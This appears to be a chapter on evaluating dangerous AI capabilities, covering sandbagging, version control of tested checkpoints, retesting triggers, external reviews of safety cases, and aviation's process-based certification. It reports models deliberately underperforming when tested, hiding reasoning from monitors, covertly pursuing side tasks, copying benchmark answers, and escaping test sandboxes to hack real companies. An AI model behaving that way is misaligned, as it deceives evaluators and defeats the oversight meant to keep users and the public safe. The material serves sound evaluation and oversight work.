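In the 2024 experiments, training on good solutions worked better for some tasks than for others. Restoring the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer teaches the model very little. Training on good explanations never fully restored its ability to explain the mistake in a piece of code.

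The two studies disagree about training on other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking one ability often unlocked others, even some locked with a different password. In the 2025 game, the red team could choose the tasks on which a model underperformed, and training the model on tasks where it was already doing its best did not reveal its hidden abilities on the others. The 2025 result is the safer guide because the red team was trying to win and used a larger model. A developer should therefore fine-tune on solved examples of the dangerous task itself.

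The game also shows that hours alone can be a poor measure of elicitation effort. The testers spent 160 person-hours on methods that did not involve training and still misjudged most of the models. Once they could train the models, they brought out the hidden abilities within another 80 hours. The change of method clearly mattered, although the testers also had the benefit of the first 160 hours.

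Both studies depended on good solutions for the model to learn from. The testers of Cyber-20 have such solutions because people wrote the exercises. Nobody could write a demonstration of a task that no human can do. Reinforcement learning needs only someone who can recognise success, but trainers can't reward the right approach if the model never tries it.

METR suggests in its guidelines that a developer could use a locked model to check its own testers. The developer would lock an older model of known ability, give it to the team without the password, and record how much of that ability the team recovered. The result would be better evidence of how well the team elicits ability than the number of hours it spends. But Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models, including their practice round, which they say is too few to estimate how often a method works. Their tests also had clear right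 answers, and underperformance may be harder to notice in open-ended work.

A real model that sandbagged would not need a password if it could tell a test from ordinary use, because it could treat the test itself as the signal to do badly. More attempts and larger budgets might not help, since the model would make the same choice each time. Such a model might be easier to catch than a password-locked one if it wrote out its plan in its reasoning, or harder if it adapted to resist the testers. Testers can search the transcripts for such reasoning and make some exercises look like ordinary work. Fine-tuning changes the model instead of relying on its cooperation, so Larch's score after training on a few solved exercises deserves more weight than its score after another week of prompting.

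## Version control of models, tasks and test settings

Fine-tuning Larch on a few solved exercises produces a second model, which the developer will never release. In a thorough test, the testers may create many such variants and run them in different harnesses, with or without safeguards. Each score applies only to the combination of model, harness and safeguards that was tested, and the public will get a different combination.

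Version control means labelling and storing every version of something so that people can later tell which one they used. In a safety argument, it supports the claim that the model the developer tested is the same as the one it is releasing, or differs only in ways that do not matter.

### Differences that matter

In an inability argument, the tested and released versions should usually differ. The developer switches off Larch's safeguards for the test and gives it extra tools, because an attacker might find ways to do the same. The differences are acceptable if the tested version is at least as capable as an attacker could make the released one. Adding a web search tool only at release is a problem because it could make the released version more capable than the tested one.

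Training a model to stop refusing normally raises its score on dangerous tasks, but it may also damage the model's abilities. The developer can check for damage by running the model before and after this training on harmless programming tasks of similar difficulty. If the version without refusals does worse on those, its low score on Cyber-20 is weaker evidence about the version the public will get.

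A model can also change while it is being tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks and tasks need fixing. A developer that keeps training its model during that time will have a newer checkpoint before the results arrive. It can either stop changing the model during the test or repeat the test on the final checkpoint.

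### What to fix and record

For Cyber-20, the developer should fix seven things before the final runs and record them for each run.

| Item | What the record should contain | How a mix-up could hide an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The digital fingerprint of the model file | The testers ran an earlier, weaker checkpoint. |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message) | The full text | The prompt told the model to decline hacking tasks. |
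| Safeguards | Which ones were on | A filter blocked the model's commands, and the grader counted failures. |
| Harness | The code version, the tools, and the limits on tokens and time | An old version cut long commands short. |
| Task set | The version of every exercise | The target computer in one exercise never started. |
| Grader | The version of the grading program, or the AI model and instructions that did the grading | An update made the grader stricter. |
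| Network access | What the model could reach during the run | The model could not download a tool that the exercise requires. |

A matching fingerprint shows that the testers had the right file, but they may still have run it badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company serves it. Some companies limit how much text the model can take in, and some store its weights less precisely to save memory. Errors in the software that runs the model or formats its conversations can also weaken it. The record should therefore name the company that served the model and any settings it disclosed.

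A model's answers can also vary between runs with identical settings, even with randomness set to zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests. If Larch solves 2 exercises in a rerun instead of 1, that difference alone is no reason to suspect that testers ran the wrong checkpoint.

US guidance on these matters is still being developed. NIST released an initial public draft of its practices for automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The voluntary practices cover choosing and running a benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results, for both AI agents and plain language models. In November, NIST opened comments on a separate draft about uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

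The international network built its July guidance on NIST AI 800-2. The network asks evaluators to record the exact version of their code and to tag each log with its purpose, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final one. It also suggests numbering evaluations as programmers number software. Version 1.0.0 would become 2.0.0 after a new design, 1.1.0 after an addition, and 1.0.1 after a bug fix. These numbers show the type of change, not its effect on the score. If a repair to Cyber-20's grader raised Larch's score from 1 to 6, the new version would be only 1.0.1, even though the developer's argument would no longer hold.

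Public reports seldom contain this much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structured record for evaluation results and applies it to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Developers may have the missing settings in their own files, but outside readers cannot use them unless they are published.

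An evaluation card also traces each score to the specific test behind it. In one example, the card shows that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a smaller benchmark, MATH-500, as reported by one outside organisation. The same kind of detail would help a reader of a safety case who sees only "cyber test: 5%".

However, the cards were not designed to show that the tested model is the same as the released one. Reuel and colleagues match different names for a model, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", so that results from different sources can be compared. Someone checking a release needs to keep such names apart, since a general name can cover several checkpoints. The reproducibility check also mainly covers settings for generating text, such as the prompt template and the token limit, so a result could pass it without any statement about safeguards or network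 access.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The institute estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model could not complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on technology that runs industrial equipment.

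A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint with the same name. It completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later iterations of a model can meaningfully change estimates of what it can do.

The 32-step range alone gives that conclusion little support. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small samples, two equally capable checkpoints would show a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower results strengthen the case. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there, a combined difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but these runs do not prove it.

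If Anthropic had cited the April result as evidence that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the later successes would have weakened that argument. Either further training explains them and the April result no longer applied to the current model, or luck explains them and the April result had never been good evidence of inability. AISI had already cautioned against reading much into the failure, because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems, not the industrial ones.

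With few runs, it is also hard to show that a difference between versions does not matter. Suppose one checkpoint succeeds 30% of the time and a newer one 60%. With ten runs of each, Fisher's exact test would detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level only about one time in eight. Detecting it four times in five would take between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint. A finding of "no significant difference" after ten runs of each is therefore very little evidence that two versions perform alike.

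A developer that changes only the product's greeting message can reasonably argue that the change has no effect on hacking ability. It can't make that argument after training the model further, and rerunning Cyber-20 on the new checkpoint is usually easier than proving that the old and new checkpoints are equivalent.

The retest should include runs with the old settings, because a developer that changes the checkpoint and the harness together cannot tell which of them changed the score. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of shorter cyber tasks so that results stay comparable over time, though it acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. A developer could rerun Cyber-20 with the old settings, then again with the best harness and budget available. The first runs would show whether the model had changed, and the second would show what it can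 do now.

### METR's correction

The calculation that turns a set of runs into a published figure needs a version number too. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds with a given probability. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes an expert time t to complete. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

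Until 3 March 2026, METR's code mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model solves most of the tasks in the set, so a flatter curve through its results falls to 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026).

The mistake had generally made 80% time horizons too short, so it understated what the strongest models could do reliably, even though it overstated what they could do half the time. A developer that based its safety threshold on the 80% figure might therefore have cleared a model that was over the threshold, whereas using the 50% figure would have erred on the side of caution.

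None of the models, tasks or transcripts had changed, so METR could correct its figures by recalculating them. METR lists the correction in a dated log and keeps results from versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its task suite apart, so readers can see which figures predate the fix. It also labels one entry "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", so readers know that later checkpoints of the model may perform differently.

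A 20% change is small compared with the other uncertainties. METR notes that the confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, and it considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, would cut the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Developers should name the version of the task set before the test starts, because a developer that chose between two versions after seeing the scores could pick the one that kept its model under the threshold.

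### When the settings were not as recorded

A detailed record can be wrong. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. According to a CNN report quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company, for giving the model internet access.

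Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes similar incidents at Anthropic to configuration errors too, but in OpenAI's incident an AI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Checking the settings before a test might catch a configuration error, but it would not catch an escape like this, because the settings are correct when the test begins. Testers therefore also need to record what the model connects to while it runs.

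Such faults can go unnoticed for some time. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its own incidents in a review it began after OpenAI's disclosure. A testing company's mistakes may also affect several of the developers that use it. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test by Irregular, which was also involved in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

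Unintended internet access casts most doubt on high scores, because the model may have looked up the answers. It is less likely to make a score too low, although a model that pursues the wrong target may run out of tokens and fail the exercise.

An open network that nobody noticed weakens an inability argument mainly by casting doubt on the rest of the record. A reader has less reason to believe that the testers used the right checkpoint or kept the safeguards off. In the earlier calculation, if discovering the open network cuts a reader's confidence that the evaluation was sound from 90% to 60%, the ratio in favour of inability falls from 7.4 to 2.6.

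The incident is also direct evidence about the model. If Larch had solved only 1 of 20 exercises but broken into a real company during the test, its developer could hardly keep citing the score as evidence that Larch cannot help a novice attacker. The break-in would set a lower bound on the model's ability, and the testers would have to explain why the exercises had not revealed that ability.

To repair the result, the testers should use network logs to find the affected runs, check every other setting against what actually happened, and repeat the test. They should publish the original scores with the new ones so that nobody can quietly drop an inconvenient run. They also need to confirm that the model is contained before it resumes work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists this step among ten voluntary US practices.

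### Expiry and retesting

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a possible international standard, describes evaluation results as "time-bound". It gives two reasons that apply particularly to AI: a system's surroundings can change, and some systems change themselves. Over time, a score stops supporting conclusions about the current model and what attackers can do with it.

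The developer should decide in advance which events will trigger a retest. How much it has to repeat depends on what changed:

- *The weights.* After any further training, the developer needs a new test. Training on a harmless subject counts too, because a model that becomes better at ordinary programming may also become better at hacking.
- *The product.* If the developer adds a tool or raises the token limit beyond what it tested, it should rerun the exercises with the new tool or limit.
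- *The safeguards.* If Cyber-20 ran without safeguards, weakening them later does not affect the score. Any separate argument that relies on the safeguards needs new evidence.
- *The tasks or grader.* If only the grader was wrong, the testers can regrade the saved transcripts. If an exercise was broken, they have to repair and rerun it.
- *The attackers.* A better public harness or a fall in prices can make an unchanged model more dangerous, so the developer should test the model with whatever has become available.

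No general formula predicts how much capability a given amount of training will add, so the developer cannot calculate how long a score will remain valid. It can retest sooner when the score is close to the threshold, and it can run Cyber-20 at intervals during training. If successive checkpoints solve 1, 1, 2 and 4 exercises, the next may well reach 5, and the developer should shorten the interval.

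In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, that length would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, the interval between evaluation rounds that Anthropic adopted in 2024. The trend compares different models, so it does not show how fast one model improves in training. The next two models that AISI reported on also did much better than the trend predicted.

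A calendar limit is still useful as a backstop, because a developer may not hear when attackers find a better method. Larch's result could carry a note that it covers checkpoint 0412, with the listed tools, until 8 November 2026 or the first trigger, whichever comes sooner.

The developer can repeat an automated test such as Cyber-20 after every change, but not a human uplift study. It could use Cyber-20 as a screen and repeat the human study only when the score rises. This is safe only if results from earlier models show that the Cyber-20 score tends to rise when a model becomes more useful to novices.

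## Review of evaluations and of the arguments built on them

Run logs and dated scores support a result only if someone checks them. Larch's last backing claim was that a person outside the test team had read every Cyber-20 transcript and found no solved task marked as a failure. A developer who says that outsiders "reviewed" an evaluation may mean much less than that.

### Four depths of review

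| What the reviewer does | Errors this can catch | Errors this will usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | A conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, undefined terms, figures that do not add up | Anything the report omits or gets wrong |
| Reads the run transcripts | Refusals, commands that the harness dropped, near misses, answers copied from the internet | A hidden flaw in the grader, runs that the team left out, a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one |
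| Audits the tasks and grader | Impossible tasks, correct answers marked wrong, loopholes | Weak elicitation, the wrong checkpoint |
| Reruns the test | Luck, mistakes in running the test, misreported scores | Any fault in the tasks, grader or harness that both runs share |

A deeper review does not always include the shallower ones. For example, someone who reruns Cyber-20 with the original grader may never look at how the grader works.

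Reading a report takes the least effort of any form of review and depends most on the developer's candour. Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic privately admitted methodological problems with these experiments and thought the model's true performance was probably lower than the published results. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

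### An audit that overturned a benchmark

In SWE-bench Pro, a model must add a feature to existing software, and hidden tests check whether the new code works. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI uses such measurements in safety decisions, although the benchmark does not directly test a dangerous capability. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

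An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and judged 249 to be broken. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

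OpenAI found four main faults:

- The tests demand details that the instructions never mention, such as a particular way of writing the code.
- The instructions leave out a whole requirement that the tests check.
- The instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.

Tests that check too little make scores too high, while the other faults make them too low. The engineers and the agents disagreed mostly about tests that check too little. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, the engineers found faults in 24.7% of the benchmark and the agents in 23.3%, so both reviews imply that nearly a quarter of the tasks make scores too low.

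Faults of this kind make an inability claim look stronger than it is. Suppose 6 of the 20 exercises in Cyber-20 are impossible. A model that can solve 30% of sound exercises would average 6 on a fully sound test, above the threshold of 5, but only 4.2 on Cyber-20. Larch's result would then be 1 out of 14, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%, compared with about 22% if all 20 exercises were sound. The developer's threshold corresponds to 25%, so Larch's score would no longer rule out a success rate above it.

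Other faults push scores up. Hyrax (2026) reports an audit by the coding company Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs, on the web or in the project's own history. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. These figures suggest the model could have solved most of those tasks without looking anything up. Cursor found the copying in the transcripts but had to rerun the test to measure how much it raised the score. The ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after noticing similar copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

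Such problems also occurred in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, even though three experts had independently checked every task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the hidden tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mention. Someone who read only the transcript would see a plausible fix marked as a failure and might assume that the fix contained a subtle bug.

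Checking only the tasks that a model fails mainly finds errors that lower scores. This suits an argument that the model lacks a capability, but it would be one-sided in a comparison of products. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because the model had seen the answers in training. Errors that lower scores and errors that raise them can partly cancel out, so a plausible total score is not evidence that the tasks are sound. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation after its July audit.

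### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

Even an accurate score can support a bad argument. Google DeepMind's case about Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic understanding of what it is and where it is operating (situational awareness). It then cites tests on proxy tasks to show that Gemini does not have both.

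*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it, and their first notes already contained many of the problems they later documented.

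Some of the problems were undefined terms. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not specify whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory it might have when in use. These gaps matter because testing a model without tools provides little evidence about a model that can edit the code behind Google Search.

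The reviewers also considered the situational awareness suite narrow and thought the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

The reviewers' criticism of the premises was more fundamental. One premise is that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind infers from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labels its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has worked so far, which they called an intuitive analogy. For the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness, DeepMind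 cites expert consensus and two sources, but the reviewers concluded that the sources show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

The reviewers offered two counter-examples to the premise about oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a bad software release. The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both events were accidents, but the CrowdStrike case is a good objection because someone who wanted to cause the same damage might have needed only access to the update system.

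The reviewers then wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They criticised the use of test results, the reliance on human oversight, and the absence of assurance about DeepMind's processes and organisation. A counter-case puts objections together because a developer who answers them one by one can miss that several undermine the same step. It shows only that the argument has not established that the model is safe, not that the model is dangerous.

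Two reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence formally, using the same kind of comparison as the earlier Larch calculation. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful". They published no numbers because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. In addition, the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing, and no formula for combining results can settle that.

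DeepMind had little part in the review. It clarified its top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers' account of these contacts mentions no reply to their findings. Some of the definitions and analyses they found missing may exist inside the company. The reviewers also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it as research. If it was research, the complaints about missing risk targets are somewhat unfair, but the objections to its premises apply either way.

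### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much more access when it reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments, two about sabotage by its models and one about automated research and development (R&D).

| Review | Non-public evidence | Main objection | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | The model might reason about bad goals without writing this down | METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12, and Anthropic corrected a statement about training |
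| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | The model might recognise the alignment tests as tests, and little evidence limited what it could do | METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues after Anthropic revised the report |
| May 2026: automated R&D by Claude Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, some monitoring results, an internal review | The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees | METR dropped 1 significant and 1 minor issue because it expected Anthropic to revise the report |

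A shorter list of issues means the report improved, often because Anthropic explained something better. The model and most of the evidence about it stayed the same.

The correction about training was more substantial. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning, which could teach it to hide that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider could not have found this error by rereading the report or rerunning the tests. METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them,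 but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

The May review shows how a summary can hide weak evidence. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three thought this likely and two thought it already possible. After following up with those five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR considered it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

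The other answers were also less reassuring than they sounded, because the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as a "no". Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so it could not catch answers that were mistakenly reassuring. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

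METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in all three reviews. In May, it relied substantially on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research. In March, METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is reasonable evidence about a released model, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release one. A developer that reports only METR's agreement leaves out that METR would probably have disagreed in May on Anthropic's evidence alone.

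As a condition of access, Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews, but it did not do so, and the only redaction was a rewording of one minor issue in March. Participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several companies, had no right to approve its publication. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company independently, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so.

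New information can also make a favourable review out of date. For models it released later in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

The METR and DeepMind reviews complement each other. METR had enough access to discover that a statement was false, but it mostly assessed claims that Anthropic had chosen to make. The DeepMind reviewers could verify few facts about DeepMind and spent more of their effort asking whether it had framed the problem correctly. They could have rerun DeepMind's published tests, but their list of steps does not include a rerun.

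### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Even a good review helps little if the person deciding on the release does not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) argues that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-generated documents have made this less certain. The paper proposes two additional documents.

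An *Understanding Basis* explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It has to show that the argument is coherent, rests on evidence, and either agrees with outside knowledge or explains any disagreement. It also lists what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are close enough to the truth for the purpose. In Larch's case, one would be the assumption that 20 exercises can stand in for real attacks.

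In a *Personal Understanding Statement*, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. She supports this claim by showing that she can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether it matters. An examiner could ask Larch's decision-maker what the score would mean if six exercises were impossible, or which finding would make her cancel the release. Someone who had read only the summary would struggle to answer either question.

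The evidence for the proposal is thin. The paper applies it to the fictional company RobotCorp and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reports that this led to changes in the RobotCorp system and its safety case. The paper also presents tests of understanding, but nobody had taken them when it was written, so it is unknown whether people who pass make better decisions. An AI could also write both documents, which would recreate the problem they are meant to solve. Helping a decision-maker understand a weak test also does not make the test stronger.

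Live questioning and the list of things not understood seem worth adopting before anyone has tested the full method, because they take little effort and are hard to do well after reading only a summary. To explain the survey result of "none of the 16" aloud, a decision-maker would need to know that five people had first answered differently.

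## Whether good process can replace a missing measurement

Sometimes a developer has no usable score because the test is too dangerous to run, the tasks are too easy for the newest models, or the model cheated. If Larch's developer had an excellent team but no result from Cyber-20, the team's skill would be backing with no direct evidence to support. But the definition of backing doesn't settle whether people should ever accept good process instead of a measurement, and aviation seems to offer a precedent for doing so.

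### The argument from aviation

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can measure some safety properties to the level that safety requires.
2. When the property is the reliability of critical aircraft software, regulators accept a disciplined process instead.
3. Nobody can now measure some dangerous capabilities of AI models well enough either.
4. Regulators should therefore accept a disciplined process for those capabilities too.

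The argument that good process can replace a missing measurement should be taken seriously, because airliners fly on software whose failure rate nobody demonstrated in advance. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) mentions case studies of software in service that suggest fewer than one failure per ten million hours. Anyone who rejects the argument has to explain why a method that seems to work for aircraft would not work for AI.

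### What testing can show

The first premise is true of aircraft software. The usual target for a critical aircraft system is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, the target is not excessive. Yet Habli and colleagues report that testing before release can generally demonstrate a rate of only about one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours.

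Longer testing helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that remain rarely cause failures. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, engineers fixed faults as they found them, and raising the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took nearly 12 times as much total testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

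The third premise also holds for some capabilities, such as help with novel biological weapons, but for different reasons. Testers of flight software know what a failure looks like and would only have to wait long enough to see one. Larch's testers can count flags, but they would not learn by waiting longer what the flags predict about real attacks.

AI developers usually need less precision than aircraft makers, however. Larch's developer wants to know whether the model can solve a quarter of the exercises, which doesn't require a billion hours of testing. Better tasks and elicitation could greatly improve many capability tests, so AI developers have less excuse than aircraft makers for giving up on measurement.

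### What aviation regulators accept

The second premise is misleading. The standard is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises for airborne software. It sorts software into levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have, from Level A, where the effect could be catastrophic, to Level E, which has no objectives. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the safety argument that the standard leaves implicit.

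Its main part consists of claims about the software. At Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the two claims are that the software's requirements reflect what the whole system requires of it and that the finished program satisfies those requirements. The supporting evidence includes tests of the program and of its compatibility with the computer it will run on. Planning, version control and quality assurance belong to a separate confidence argument.

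Someone defending the second premise could point out that everything Level A adds to Level B belongs to the confidence argument. Level A, which applies when a malfunction could destroy an aircraft, requires more independence and more thorough checks on the testing. But these additions strengthen confidence in evidence about a particular program. An applicant with a superb quality department and no test results would fail even at Level D. Aviation regulators accept the lack of a measured failure rate only when they have other evidence about the product.

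DO-178C also depends on work that has no equivalent for a frontier model. Holloway and Graydon explain that the standard can treat correct software as safe only because a separate process has already identified the hazards and set the requirements. Nobody has written a list of requirements that would make Larch safe if it met them all.

Copying the process into another field would be hard in any case, because the standard often doesn't explain why a set of objectives is sufficient. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on why. Holloway and Graydon also found they could not judge many of the supporting arguments without details of an actual project. They suggest this may justify the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of specific products.

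### The critics of process-based certification

Some safety engineers doubt that the process is enough even for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini wrote of an earlier version of the standard that regulators would adopt "some other, insufficient method" because nobody could prove the required reliability. They also calculated how far a method's track record can justify trust in its next product. If the method has succeeded in all n independent projects so far, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row. Even these figures are optimistic, because the next project may differ from the earlier ones in a way that matters.

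Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" between following a good process and achieving a required failure rate. The previous edition of the standard, DO-178B, included a warning that developing software to a given level does not imply any failure rate. Habli and colleagues also cite John McDermid, who found in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software that fails less often, though he did not consider this finding conclusive. They still want process evidence in a safety case, but as support for the test results.

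In *On Software Certification* (2010), Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford argue that certification should measure the product. They find it strange that regulators test whether a baby walker can withstand a specified force without tipping over, but rely on general standards for how software should be developed when they certify a pacemaker.

They describe how, in 1988, Canadian regulators required mathematical proofs in addition to tests before licensing the Darlington nuclear station. The proofs had to show that the code of the station's shutdown systems was correct, and they filled more than twenty large binders. Such a proof is evidence about the software itself, so it can make up for some of what testing cannot show. Nobody could write one for Larch, because nobody has an exact description of what it must be unable to do.

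Wassyng and colleagues think product testing has limits. Testing whether a stationary baby walker tips over cannot show whether it will roll down the stairs. Canada eventually banned baby walkers because they were probably ineffective and even well-made ones might not be safe. Cyber-20 could likewise fail to measure a relevant danger, and a more disciplined team would not fix that.

### Making software safer and knowing a model better

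The aircraft precedent does not carry over to evaluation, even if its critics are wrong about aircraft. When a reviewer finds a fault in flight software and a programmer fixes it, the aircraft becomes safer whether or not anyone measures the improvement. An evaluator who works carefully helps people know more about Larch but does not change its abilities.

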